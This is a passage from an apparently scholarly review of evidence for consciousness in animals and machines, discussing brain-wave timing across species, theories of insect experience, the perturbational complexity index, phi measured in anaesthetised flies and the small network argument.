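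More data of the same kind would not fill either gap. Recording every neuron in a crow's brain would show exactly which activity goes with moving its head, but researchers would still need a reason to treat the movement as a report. They would also still need a reason to extend the human result to macaques, even if they trained a hundred more of them to look away from stars.

Crump and Birch propose connecting the two kinds of research. Experimenters could show an animal stimuli of gradually increasing duration and look for a sudden change in performance, perhaps at 50 milliseconds. They could then check whether the change occurs at the same duration in several tasks that people seem to do better, or only, with conscious perception. It would be odd for signal strength alone to produce the same threshold in many unrelated tasks. If researchers found such a threshold in crows, they could record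 neurons during stimuli shorter and longer than it, with better grounds for thinking that they were comparing seen with unseen stimuli.

Behavioural and neural evidence could also undermine each other. If crows turned out to make the "yes" response to stimuli well below the threshold, the neurons that Nieder and colleagues found would no longer look like a correlate of experience. Or an animal might show the expected threshold in every task, while recordings showed that signals in its brain only ever ran forwards. Conscious perception in humans seems to involve feedback, so researchers would have to decide whether they had found experience without feedback or two kinds of unconscious processing. The animal's behaviour would be the same in either case.

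## What has been found in insects and other distant animals?

Researchers can train macaques and crows to signal whether they detected a faint light, and then compare brain activity between the two answers. For most other animals, researchers have only recordings of how the brain responds to a stimulus, usually from studies with some other purpose. In *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, Ehret and Romand (2022) worked out when certain brain waves occur in people who notice a stimulus, then searched such recordings for waves with similar timing in other species.

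### Human timings applied to other animals

According to Ehret and Romand, activity in roughly the first 180 milliseconds after a stimulus reflects unconscious processing in people. The awareness negativity peaks at 200 to 250 milliseconds, along with gamma activity (above 30 cycles per second) in the sensory areas. Ehret and Romand call this stage "awareness" and link it to experiencing the stimulus. From about 250 to 300 milliseconds, activity spreads more widely and can include a P3 wave. They call this stage "consciousness" and link it to using the stimulus, for instance to prepare a response. The two stages roughly correspond to Block's phenomenal and access consciousness.

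| Animal | Stimulus | Earlier activity (ms) | Later activity (ms) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Pictures, sounds or touch | 200–250 | From 250–300 | Standard for comparison |
| Macaque | Pictures | 170 | Not given | Positive |
| Macaque | Sounds | 200 | 300 | Positive |
| Crow | Grey square | 225 | 380–1,000 | Positive |
| Dolphin | Rare tones | 200 | 550 | Positive |
| Mouse | Moving dots | 200 | Not given | Positive |
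| Rat | Heat on a paw | 150 | 280 | Positive |
| Electric fish | Various | 50 | Not given | Inconclusive |
| Cuttlefish | Flash of light | 130 | Not given | Inconclusive |
| Fruit fly | Object in view | No timing, but a rhythm of 20–30 cycles per second | Not given | Inconclusive |

Ehret and Romand conclude that mammals and birds can experience what they perceive. They call this conclusion tentative because they found few suitable studies of mammals and only one of birds. They think the other recordings contain hints of experience but are inconclusive, partly because few researchers have recorded from fish, cephalopods or insects during relevant behaviour.

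### What sets the cut-off?

The rat's earlier wave comes at 150 milliseconds, which would count as unconscious processing in a person. Ehret and Romand accept it as a sign of consciousness because a smaller brain may take less time to reach the same stage. That is reasonable, but it makes the cut-off hard to set. The cuttlefish's wave comes only 20 milliseconds earlier than the rat's, and an electric fish might have a very fast brain. Without a rule for how much time to allow each species, the timings don't justify accepting the rat and rejecting the other two.

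Brain size doesn't provide such a rule. A mouse has 68 million neurons and a macaque 6.4 billion, yet the mouse's activity in the table comes later than the macaque's response to pictures. Rats and mice have fairly similar brains, but their timings differ by 50 milliseconds. Some of these differences probably come from differences between the experiments. Signals from a heated paw and from the eye take different routes, and some researchers recorded waves across the brain while others recorded single neurons.

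Researchers could remove those differences by giving every species the same flash and recording its brain in the same way. They would then know how quickly each brain processes a flash, but not when in that process an experience begins, if it ever does. In humans, researchers learn this from people's reports. To set the cut-off for a cuttlefish, they would need to know when it experiences the flash, but they need the cut-off to find out whether it experiences the flash at all.

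Ehret and Romand could rely on the order of events instead of their exact timing, since they also look for local activity followed by more widespread activity. But in almost any nervous system that connects senses to muscles, a signal reaches sensory areas before the rest. A test based on order alone would therefore include too many animals.

The crow result has a different problem, because the activity that matches the human timing did not vary with what the crow reported. The neurons that peaked at 225 milliseconds followed the brightness of the square. Nieder and colleagues found their proposed correlate in the other neurons, which followed the crow's answer, but Ehret and Romand interpret that activity as preparation for a response.

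Even in people, the awareness negativity is not a sure sign of experience. Ehret and Romand cite experiments in which it appeared although participants were unaware of the stimulus, and they treat it as a sign that awareness is possible. A matching wave in another species can hardly show more than that. The mammals' results are easier to accept because their waves come from a cortex homologous to ours, but that support comes mostly from shared ancestry, and the timing of the waves adds little.

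### Attention in the fly brain

Ehret and Romand describe experiments in which researchers recorded the combined electrical activity of many neurons in two parts of the fruit fly's brain. These were the mushroom bodies, which are important for learning, and the central body, part of the central complex, which helps the fly keep its direction. When a fly held an object in the centre of its view, both areas showed rhythmic activity at 20 to 30 cycles per second. This activity grew stronger when the fly had reason to attend to the object, for example because it associated the object with the smell of banana.

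The smell does not change how the object looks, so the stronger rhythm reflects what the object means to the fly. This is good evidence that flies attend selectively, but weaker evidence that they experience what they attend to. In humans, attention can change gamma activity whether or not a person sees the stimulus, and flies cannot report what they experience to help researchers separate the two. Ehret and Romand suggest that the fly may have experienced the object, but they also mention that evolution may have prepared flies to respond automatically to certain stimuli. They would find the result more persuasive if the fly's attention depended on something it had freely learned and stored in long-term memory.

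Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, describe similar findings in honeybees. In awake bees, activity at 18 cycles per second is synchronised across brain areas. Bees in a virtual-reality arena show distinctive activity in the visual part of the brain before they choose between two stimuli.

Chittka and colleagues compare the insect rhythms to human beta waves (up to about 30 cycles per second), while Ehret and Romand compare the fly's rhythm to the faster human gamma waves. If the same rhythm can count as similar to either, frequency is not a very demanding test. Chittka and colleagues regard the similarity as suggestive but not proof.

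A more demanding proposed experiment uses surprise. Suppose a person hears the notes CCCA over and over. The A differs from the notes just before it, and the brain responds to this local surprise even in people who are unconscious. If the person then hears CCCC, the last note is surprising only if they have learned the longer pattern. In humans, the response to this global surprise is linked to conscious awareness. Researchers have so far tested only local surprises in flies, using flashes of one colour followed by a flash of another.

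If a fly responded to the global surprise, it would share a correlate with conscious humans that is much more specific than a rhythm at a similar frequency. But Browning and Veit's warning would still apply, because a nonconscious animal might have evolved its own way of tracking patterns.

Researchers can also compare phases of sleep. Bees have three, and flies alternate between quiet sleep and an active phase in which parts of the brain show rhythmic activity. Chittka and colleagues compare the active phase to human rapid-eye-movement sleep, when most dreams occur. Comparing phases within one fly avoids some of the problems of comparing a fly with a human, but researchers would still need some reason to think that the fly has experiences while awake or in active sleep.

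### From the midbrain to the insect brain

Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, take a different approach and start from what a brain does. Their argument has four steps:

1. The vertebrate midbrain and the structures connected to it combine information about an animal's surroundings, movements and needs in a single model.
2. This kind of modelling is sufficient for the capacity to have subjective experience.
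3. The insect brain does the same kind of modelling.
4. Insects therefore probably have the capacity for subjective experience.

When an animal turns its head, the image of the world sweeps across its eyes. The model described in the first step helps the animal distinguish this movement from that of an approaching predator, and combining several senses makes the distinction more accurate than correcting each one separately. As in Merker's account, the model also helps the animal choose what to do, with possible actions competing in the midbrain and basal ganglia until one wins.

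For the second step, Klein and Barron rely mainly on Merker's evidence from brain damage, anaesthesia and children who lack most of their cortex. For the third, they match parts of the insect brain with parts of the vertebrate brain:

| Task | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal among surrounding objects | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Learning and memory | Several regions of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
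| Registering hunger and other needs | Hypothalamus and nearby nuclei | Small clusters of neurons that adjust activity elsewhere |
| Choosing between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, the region linking the other areas |

The comparison concerns what these structures do and does not require shared ancestry. Birch describes it as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory of consciousness.

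Merker himself denied that insects were conscious. He relied on an older view that an insect's brain only gathers sensory information, while clusters of neurons further down the body select its actions. Klein and Barron reply that small injuries near the central complex can abolish an insect's ability to start moving on its own, which suggests that the brain controls the insect's actions.

Others doubt that insects have enough neurons to be conscious. A honeybee has fewer than a million, and Key and colleagues give figures of about 100,000 for an adult fruit fly and 2,000 for a young larva. Klein and Barron answer that numbers matter only if they affect how the brain is organised. The human nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, is larger than a bee's entire brain, yet in the bee a handful of widely branching neurons does a comparable job. A small brain can therefore perform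 some of the same functions as a large one, but this is relevant to experience only if experience depends on function.

Their argument does not imply that every animal is conscious. Box jellyfish hunt with well-developed eyes, but each sense organ controls only the muscles near it, so the animal has no central model. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has a centralised nervous system and can learn, but it has no senses that tell it where things are. When hungry, it moves about at random, whereas a hungry ant returns to a place where it found food before.

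### Objections to each step

Few of the critics doubt that the midbrain integrates information, but Hill (2016), in *Insects*, points out that the cortex does too. For example, magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex can interfere with how a person combines sight and touch. The midbrain's integrated model is therefore no reason to think that experience arises there rather than in the cortex.

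Hill's main objection is to the second step. If damage to the midbrain abolishes consciousness, the midbrain is necessary, but the argument needs it to be sufficient. Only people with little or no cortex could show that, and Hill finds the behaviour of the children Merker describes too simple to be good evidence. People with blindsight can turn towards objects and follow them without consciously seeing them, and a child's smile or cry might be an unconscious signal that evolved to attract care.

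In *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, Key (2016) argues that midbrain processing is nonconscious, so finding something similar in insects gives no reason to think they have experiences. He approves of looking for shared functions but thinks Klein and Barron chose the wrong one. He also says their conclusion is no stronger than the claim that any animal with a central nervous system can have experiences. This last criticism seems unfair, since Klein and Barron explain why a nematode does not qualify.

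Klein and Barron reply with their distinction between the capacity for experience and its contents. They add that whether an animal ever uses the capacity may depend on other parts of the brain. They allow that humans may need a cortex to supply the contents, because awareness might be impossible without any.

This makes the human evidence easier to account for, but it weakens the conclusion about insects. If the human midbrain cannot produce experience without the cortex, an insect might have the same capacity without experiencing anything. Klein and Barron could answer that the insect's own sensory areas provide the content. That is possible, but studies of people who have lost cortex cannot show that a midbrain-like system with input from an insect's senses is enough for experience.

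Hill also questions the third step. Bees and flies do something like planning and decision-making, but he doubts that they are capable of the complex forms that go with conscious experience in people. Adamo (2016), in *Subjective experience in insects*, objects that Klein and Barron define subjective experience so broadly that some modern robots might have it. She adds that the extra neurons needed for experience would take up a larger share of an insect's resources than of a mammal's, which could weaken natural selection for experience.

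In her argument about the resources experience would use, Adamo assumes that it requires extra neurons. Klein and Barron think it comes with a system that a moving insect already needs to find its way and choose what to do. Researchers therefore cannot use Adamo's argument to settle whether insects have experience unless they already know what experience requires. Her point about robots is harder to answer, because engineers can build machines that track their position, surroundings and battery charge to select an action.

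Some critics also cite Morgan's Canon, the rule that behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. Klein and Barron reply that the objection assumes experience is a higher process, whereas they argue that it is old and widespread. Their reply answers the objection well, but it isn't evidence that insects have experience.

### Does a fly have the wiring for pain?

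In 2016 Key proposed other functions to look for. He suggested that a conscious brain must contain networks that represent its own sensory processing and must be able to summarise detailed sensory information. Klein and Barron answered that insects can do both in some sense, but they suspected that this would not satisfy Key. In insects, neurons in the visual and smell areas summarise incoming signals, and central areas send signals back to the sensory ones.

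Key and colleagues set a stricter requirement in 2021. They argue that a brain can experience a stimulus only if it monitors its own processing of that stimulus with *forward models*, circuits that predict what another circuit will do. Suppose a signal S arrives from a burnt foot and a sensory pathway turns it into an output R. The monitoring works as follows:

1. A forward model outside the pathway receives a copy of S and calculates a prediction, f(S), of the pathway's output.
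2. A separate comparator calculates the error, R − f(S), and sends it back to improve the model.
3. Another forward model, which also receives information from the rest of the brain, predicts the output of the model in step 1. It broadcasts its prediction widely.

Key and colleagues argue that the human cortex can do this. In their view, another animal can feel pain only if it has separate regions for these calculations, suitable connections between the regions, and the right timing.

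Key and colleagues examined how fruit flies process harmful stimuli. A larva rolls away from heat or a jab, and this movement can be produced by circuits in its nerve cord alone, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. They found nothing outside these circuits that monitors them. The brain can adjust the response, but that does not show that the larva feels anything.

The mushroom bodies come closer to the requirement. When a larva learns that a smell goes with something harmful, some of its neurons compare the harmful signal with the output of the mushroom bodies and send back an error signal. These neurons are comparators of a kind, but they mix information about the smell and the harm, and are part of the learning circuit rather than a separate monitor. Flies also still react to harmful stimuli after researchers destroy their mushroom bodies.

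In adult flies, an electric shock activates the fan-shaped body, part of the central complex. Artificially activating neurons there makes a fly avoid a place as though it had been shocked. But blocking these neurons also disrupts the fly's avoidance of a smell it has learned to associate with shocks, even when no shock occurs. Key and colleagues conclude that the fan-shaped body helps control movement and does not produce pain. Since none of the regions they examined has the connections their model requires, they infer that flies cannot feel pain.

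Key and colleagues call their argument presumptive and accept that their model or the known map of the fly's brain may be incomplete. The requirement itself is a bigger weakness. Their evidence for it is that disrupting the relevant circuits in people disrupts pain, which shows at most that a human brain needs those circuits. Even a brain that met the whole requirement would not necessarily feel pain on their account, because they describe the resulting states as preconscious and leave open what makes them conscious.

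Insects have forward models of some kind. Flies use a copy of their own movement commands to cancel the visual effects of turning. In dragonflies, some visual neurons become more responsive where a moving target is about to appear. Key and colleagues require models that monitor sensory processing and each other, which these findings don't show. They note that the human cerebellum also uses forward models to control movement, although people can have experiences without a cerebellum.

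### A common framework for choosing

In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) replace their comparison between brain regions with a more abstract account of the problem those regions solve. A foraging bee has to weigh nectar against pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home. She gets her reward only at the end of a long trip, and what she needs changes with her own hunger and the state of the colony.

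In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the reward an agent can expect from taking a particular action in a particular situation. Klein and Barron think a bee needs a list of these values for each action. For example, one flower might score 5 for nectar and 6 for safety, while another scores 20 for nectar and 0 for safety. Adding the scores would favour the second flower, even if a spider is sitting on it. The bee therefore needs a way to choose that does not always reduce the list to a weighted sum.

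To calculate these lists, her brain has to combine different kinds of information, including what she sees, how she is moving, what she needs and what she has learned. Klein and Barron use the term "phenomenal interface", written π, for the process that puts all this into a common framework. They think the central complex and mushroom bodies carry it out together in insects. The central complex keeps track of directions and corrects for the insect's own movement, while the mushroom bodies help attach value to objects. For instance, a food smell can attract a hungry fly and leave a well-fed one indifferent.

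Klein and Barron consider this process a good basis for experience because it represents the world from the animal's position and according to what matters to it. Such a representation resembles a point of view, but it does not answer Hill's objection about sufficiency. Klein and Barron say they start by assuming that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness, and they do not try to derive experience from the computation. They compare their strategy to early genetics, when Thomas Hunt Morgan explained why some traits are inherited together before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. Like Klein and colleagues' comparison with fruit-fly genes, this one is limited because nobody can see an experience.

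The theory offers an answer to Adamo's point about robots. A room-cleaning robot may also locate itself and choose where to go, but Klein and Barron say it counts only if it solves these problems in the same way as π. They exclude nematodes on similar grounds, because a nematode's drives mostly operate in parallel and inhibit one another without entering a common framework.

The answer depends on how abstractly one describes π. The description must be loose enough to include blind people, whose brains must solve the problem without sight. Klein and Barron expect such a description to include other mammals and claim that it includes insects. They leave open whether any computer could fit it. A slightly stricter description could exclude bees and still cover every human. This is Shevlin's specificity problem again, and the human evidence does not settle which description to use.

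### What insects do

Other evidence about insects comes from their behaviour and doesn't require a theory of which brain process is the correlate of consciousness. In one experiment that Chittka and colleagues describe, bumblebees learned that a blue target on the left held sugar water and a green one on the right did not. The researchers then showed them a turquoise target in the middle. Bees given an unexpected, tiny drop of sugar solution beforehand flew to it sooner than other bees. After a simulated predator attack, bees were more hesitant about ambiguous targets. In people, we would call these responses optimistic and pessimistic.

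Bumblebees repeatedly returned to roll small balls even though they received no food for doing so, and younger bees did this more than older ones. After robotic spiders had briefly trapped them on artificial flowers, bumblebees sometimes rejected safe flowers. In another study, honeybees received sugar for correct choices and bitter quinine for mistakes. They opted out more often when a task was difficult, which improved their success rate. They might have been judging how certain they were or using learned associations.

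These experiments show that a bee's behaviour can depend on past events in ways that resemble mood, play and perhaps confidence, but they do not identify a neural correlate of consciousness. For example, the optimistic response depends on the signalling chemical dopamine. This shows that dopamine contributes to the behaviour, but not that it produces a good feeling.

Behaviour that looks emotional can also occur without a brain. After repeated shocks that they cannot escape, many animals stop trying to escape even when they can. This state resembles hopelessness, but researchers have produced it in decapitated cockroaches. Chittka and colleagues accept that it is therefore not necessarily evidence of feeling. They add that antidepressants relieve the state in some intact insects. They think the drugs would be unlikely to work in an animal whose brain was disconnected. If so, the brain is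 involved in intact insects, but a brain can influence behaviour without producing feelings.

Chittka and colleagues think the combined evidence makes conscious experience in insects "at least plausible", though they do not claim to have proved it. A sceptic might object that an engineer could program a robot to do any of these things without experience. Chittka and colleagues reply that engineering and evolution work differently, and that nature has no room for animals that merely pretend to show signs of consciousness. But an insect without experience would not be pretending, because avoiding flowers after a spider attack would help it survive whether or not it felt afraid.

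## Do measures of complexity or function carry over to simpler systems and machines?

A correlate not tied to anatomy would avoid the problem of matching brain areas and brain waves across very different species. If experience correlated with some general property of activity, such as its complexity, researchers could look for that property in a person, a rat, a fly or a computer. They can already measure such properties, and one measure works very well in people.

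### A pulse and its echo

An experience seems to be both unified and specific. A spectator at a football match sees one scene and not two separate halves of it, and the scene differs from countless others the spectator might have seen. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, inferred that a conscious brain needs areas that influence one another but do not all behave alike. They call these requirements integration and differentiation, and they designed the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to detect the two together. Researchers calculate it in five steps:

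1. They hold a magnetic coil against the head and deliver a brief pulse, which activates the cortex underneath. They repeat this roughly 150 to 250 times.
2. They record the response with 60 EEG electrodes, average it over the repetitions and keep the first 300 milliseconds.
3. They estimate from the voltages how active each point on the cortex was. In a table with a row for each point and a column for each moment, they enter 1 where the pulse had a statistically clear effect and 0 everywhere else.
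4. They run the table through a compression algorithm to find out how much information it contains.
5. They normalise the result, which means correcting it for the proportion of ones in the table.

The Lempel-Ziv algorithm compresses a string of digits by reading it from left to right and cutting it into pieces. A piece ends as soon as it contains something the algorithm could not have copied from earlier digits.

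| String | Pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0100111010001011 | 0, 1, 00, 11, 101, 000, 1011 | 7 |

After the first two digits, each digit in the upper string repeats the one two places earlier, so a single copying instruction can produce the rest. New combinations keep appearing in the lower string, so it contains more information.

Researchers normalise the measure by dividing it by the source entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the proportion of ones. Both strings are half ones, so H is 1 and the division changes nothing. If only a tenth of the digits were ones, H would be about 0.47. Such a string compresses easily just because it is mostly zeros, and dividing by 0.47 corrects for that.

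PCI can be low because the brain's response to a pulse stays local or because it is widespread but uniform. Casali and colleagues found both patterns in one volunteer, who scored 0.51 while awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced only a brief response near the coil, and the score fell to 0.21. A much stronger pulse then set off a large wave across the cortex, but the score was still only 0.23 because so many areas responded in unison that the rows of the table repeated one another.

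### How well it works in people

Casali and colleagues made 208 measurements in 52 people, of whom 32 were healthy and 20 had brain injuries:

| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Lightly sedated with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep, or unconscious under one of three anaesthetics | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in: fully aware but able to move only the eyes | 0.51–0.62 |
| Recovered enough to communicate after a coma | 0.37–0.52 |
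| Minimally conscious: some signs of purposeful behaviour | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |

Everyone the researchers classed as unconscious scored 0.31 or lower, and everyone with any sign of consciousness scored 0.32 or higher. In healthy people, the result did not depend on where or how strongly the researchers stimulated the cortex. One sleeper scored 0.46 while unresponsive in rapid-eye-movement sleep and reported a dream on waking, so the index seems to follow experience more closely than responsiveness.

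A larger study gave stronger evidence for the cut-off. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, measured PCI in 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, including some who had been having experiences while disconnected from their surroundings. One cut-off separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error, partly because the researchers chose it to fit these data. Its performance in new patients is a better test, and it identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports that 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients in an independent sample scored above the same cut-off.

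Some patients who show no sign of awareness also score high. Casarotto and colleagues found 9 among 43 vegetative patients, and the independent study found 4 among 11. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, explains that PCI suits such cases because the pulse goes straight to the cortex, so a patient does not have to hear an instruction, follow it or move. These patients cannot confirm the result, but the inference is reasonable because they have human brains, although damaged ones, and the researchers tested them with the same equipment as the people who could report.

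Mallatt lists the success of PCI among the most impressive predictions of integrated information theory, which inspired it. This gives the theory limited support, because PCI is not phi, and a proponent of global workspace theory would also expect a conscious brain to respond to a pulse with widespread and varied activity. PCI is also only one of many measures. The review *Consciousness and complexity* identified 182 original studies of consciousness in people that used complexity or related quantities.

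### From people to rats

Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) were the first to calculate PCI in living animals of another species, using 12 rats (*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*). The researchers replaced the magnetic pulse with an electrical one, delivered through fine wires in the motor cortex, and recorded from 16 small screws touching the membrane around the brain. The responses were highly complex when the rats were awake and far simpler under the anaesthetics propofol and sevoflurane.

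Working with animals let the researchers look for a mechanism. Under the anaesthetics, fast activity dropped shortly after the pulse, which suggests that neurons briefly stopped firing and interrupted signalling between brain areas.

A third drug, ketamine, is a harder test. People under ketamine anaesthesia do not respond, but they often report dreams or hallucinations afterwards, and their PCI stays high. In the rats, changes that had occurred together under the other two drugs no longer did so under ketamine. Researchers could not ask the rats what they had experienced, as they could have asked human volunteers, so they could not tell which of the changes, if any, went with a loss of experience.

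In *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024) compared the rat version of PCI with measures calculated from ordinary brain activity recorded without a pulse. These measures are easier to obtain, and researchers have used them in much smaller brains.

### Complexity and phi in anaesthetised flies

Two analyses of fruit flies appear to use the same recordings, so they do not count as independent evidence. Researchers inserted a probe with 16 electrodes across half of the brain in each of 13 flies. They recorded for 18 seconds while the fly was awake and another 18 seconds under the anaesthetic isoflurane, when it no longer reacted to puffs of air. The voltage differences between neighbouring electrodes gave 15 channels. For each channel, they coded every millisecond as 1 if the voltage was above the channel's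 median and 0 otherwise.

Muñoz, Leung and colleagues (2019), in *General anaesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures*, measured *statistical complexity*, the amount of information about a string's past needed to predict its future as well as possible. They grouped together all histories that led to the same prediction. If the groups occur with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the complexity is −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ. In an endless string of alternating zeros and ones, only the last digit matters for prediction, so there are two equally likely groups and the complexity is 1 bit. A series of fair coin tosses has a complexity of 0 because past tosses don't help predict future ones.

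The compression used in PCI ranks these two strings the other way round, because a coin's results are almost impossible to compress, while the alternating string shrinks to almost nothing. Two researchers could therefore both call a brain "complex" and mean quite different things.

In the flies, the effect of anaesthesia on statistical complexity depended on the channel and on how much history the analysis included. With only 2 milliseconds of history, complexity was sometimes higher under anaesthesia. The expected fall appeared with longer histories and grew as they were extended to 11 milliseconds, the longest that Muñoz and colleagues tried. It was statistically significant in eight of the 15 channels, without correction for multiple comparisons, and absent in the outermost one.

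The other analysis estimated phi. Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*, worked in three main steps:

1. They counted how often each combination of zeros and ones across a set of channels led to each other combination 4 milliseconds later.
2. They cut the set in two on paper, by replacing the influence of one part on the other with random noise, and calculated how much this changed what the set's present state revealed about its past and future.
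3. They tried every possible cut and kept the one that made the least difference. The size of that difference is phi.

Phi is zero if at least one cut makes no difference. This happens when signals run only forwards, because cutting nonexistent backward connections changes nothing. The number of possible cuts grows very quickly with the size of the system, so the researchers analysed four channels at a time, in all 1,365 combinations.

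Phi fell under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies, throughout the recorded part of the brain. The outer, sensory areas had slightly higher phi than the central ones. The researchers had expected the central areas to have higher phi, because many biologists think that signals in the outer areas of the fly's brain run mostly forwards.

This study comes closer than the Cogitate experiment to testing phi, integrated information theory's central quantity, which Cogitate did not measure. Its measurement is still only an approximation, because each channel combines the activity of many neurons and the theory requires researchers to intervene on a system, whereas Leung and colleagues only observed it. They say their results can neither confirm nor refute the theory, partly because nobody knows whether insects are conscious.

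### What a fall under anaesthesia can show

These experiments show that isoflurane changes the state of a fly's brain, but not that the awake fly experiences anything. Even if flies had no experiences, isoflurane would still disrupt the signals between their neurons and stop them reacting to air puffs, and complexity and phi could fall just as they did. A laptop's electrical activity presumably also becomes simpler when it goes into sleep mode. In people, researchers can link a low PCI to a loss of experience because people can report afterwards whether they experienced anything.

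Flies and mammals seem to regulate sleep and wakefulness in similar ways, and the same anaesthetics make both unresponsive. This is good evidence that they share mechanisms of arousal. But in people, arousal can occur without the high perturbational complexity index (PCI) that goes with experience, as in most vegetative patients.

Comparing an awake animal's score with the human cut-off is a problem because a value such as 0.31 applies to a particular procedure in a particular kind of brain. Researchers obtained it with a magnetic pulse, 60 electrodes on the scalp and a 300-millisecond window. A table built from 16 screw electrodes on a rat's brain has far fewer rows, and in a brain as small as a fly's, signals may finish spreading long before 300 milliseconds. The rats' response also depended on where and how strongly the researchers stimulated the brain. The fly's statistical complexity,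 both awake and under anaesthesia, kept rising as the analysis included more of the past, so there is no single value to compare.

Casarotto and colleagues set their cut-off using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Researchers cannot simply set a new one for rats or flies, because these animals cannot give such reports. The same problem prevents researchers from setting a cut-off for the timing of a cuttlefish's brain waves.

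Cut-offs can fail even when carried from one group of flies to another. Leung, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Wakefulness can be distinguished from general anesthesia and sleep in flies*, applied more than 7,000 measures to the 13 flies and set a cut-off for each measure to separate waking from anaesthesia. They then tried the cut-offs on 49 new flies that were awake, anaesthetised or asleep. Only 47 measures did better than chance in every group, and they did so only at the deepest recording site, with 60 to 64 per cent accuracy. Most of the 47 reflected how long a signal stayed similar to its own recent past, and none was a familiar measure of complexity.

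Many of the failed measures still changed in the same direction in each fly. On one measure of variability, for example, a waking segment scored higher than 94 per cent of the anaesthetised segments from the same fly, but a single cut-off for all 13 flies classified only 68 per cent of segments correctly. Such measures could help an anaesthetist who has a recording of the same patient awake. They are much less useful for deciding whether an animal is ever conscious, because that requires a standard from outside the animal.

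### Could two neurons be conscious?

Measures and theories that name no anatomy also have the opposite problem of applying too widely. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, point out that for many theories one can describe a tiny network that has everything the theory asks for:

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A small network that has it |
|---|---|
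| Signals that run in both directions | Two neurons connected to each other |
| Neurons firing in synchrony | Three interconnected neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable pattern | Seven neurons: three competing, three supplying input and one adjusting sensitivity |
| A loop between perception and action | A thermostat, which two neurons could imitate |
| Complexity, as Tononi and Gerald Edelman defined it in 1998 | Nine neurons in three loosely linked clusters |

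If any of these features were sufficient for consciousness, the network that has it would be conscious. Hardly anyone believes that two connected neurons feel anything, so Herzog and colleagues conclude that each feature may be necessary but cannot be sufficient.

Theorists often respond by adding a requirement, such as attention or thought. But adding one input that favours some signals over others can give a network a simple form of attention. And a pocket calculator can find the square root of 2 better than most people can, presumably without experiencing anything.

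The nine-neuron example is the most ingenious and the least realistic. Each neuron can be in a very large number of states, and the three in a cluster reach a shared state through a series of majority votes. Each vote takes half as long as the one before, so they can fix any number of details of that state within 200 milliseconds. Real neurons could not keep speeding up like this, but the example still shows that the definition of complexity does not itself require a large network.

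The argument depends on the judgement that such networks have no experience, which nobody has a way to check. Proponents of integrated information theory reject that judgement because they accept that simple circuits can be slightly conscious. Herzog and colleagues ask whether connecting two conscious three-neuron networks would then produce one mind, two, or a new one for every loop of signals.

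As Mallatt explains, under integrated information theory only the system with the highest phi is conscious, and the parts inside it are not conscious separately. Two networks would therefore form one mind if strongly connected but remain two if weakly connected. The same rule implies that a crowd has no mind of its own, because people interact far less than the neurons in each person's head. This makes the theory consistent, but it also implies that almost any system with feedback has some experience. Finding phi above zero in a fly would therefore not distinguish it from a simple circuit. Researchers trying to detect experience in animals would have to ask how much phi the fly has and how much is enough to matter.

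A theory can avoid attributing consciousness to tiny networks by requiring a larger one, but size alone does not seem relevant. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason why this line should be more conscious than a line of three. The theory must therefore require both size and the right connections, and its proponents must explain how much is needed and why. Mallatt and Feinberg defend a theory of this type, in which consciousness is an evolved feature of complex brains. A threshold that excluded a network of nine neurons could lie almost anywhere between a nematode and a human. Evidence from humans does not show where it lies, because everyone who has ever reported an experience had a brain far above it.

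A third option is to require living tissue or some particular biological mechanism, which would exclude thermostats and calculators. It would not exclude every small network, since a few neurons growing in a dish are also alive. Herzog and colleagues think that biological theories face much the same problem. A theorist could exclude the dish by also requiring a minimum size, but would then have to justify both requirements. The biological requirement also rules out conscious machines from the start, so it needs a justification other than the wish to exclude them.

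Herzog and colleagues think consciousness can be studied scientifically, and they propose the argument as a benchmark for theories. In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) later considered what standards a theory should meet. The two-neuron argument seems a fair benchmark. It does not prove any theory false, but it forces theorists to say what they would add to the two neurons or accept that two neurons are enough for consciousness.

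### Artificial systems

A computer has no cortex and produces no awareness negativity, so evidence about neural correlates has no direct bearing on whether it is conscious. Applying the evidence requires redescribing the correlate in terms that fit a machine, and the human experiments do not show which description to choose.

A measure of complexity would not solve this problem. Engineers could disturb an artificial network, record its response and compress the recording, but they would have no cut-off for interpreting the score. According to integrated information theory, phi depends on the physical causes and effects inside the hardware, so a computer that simulated a brain perfectly would not necessarily have the same phi as the brain.

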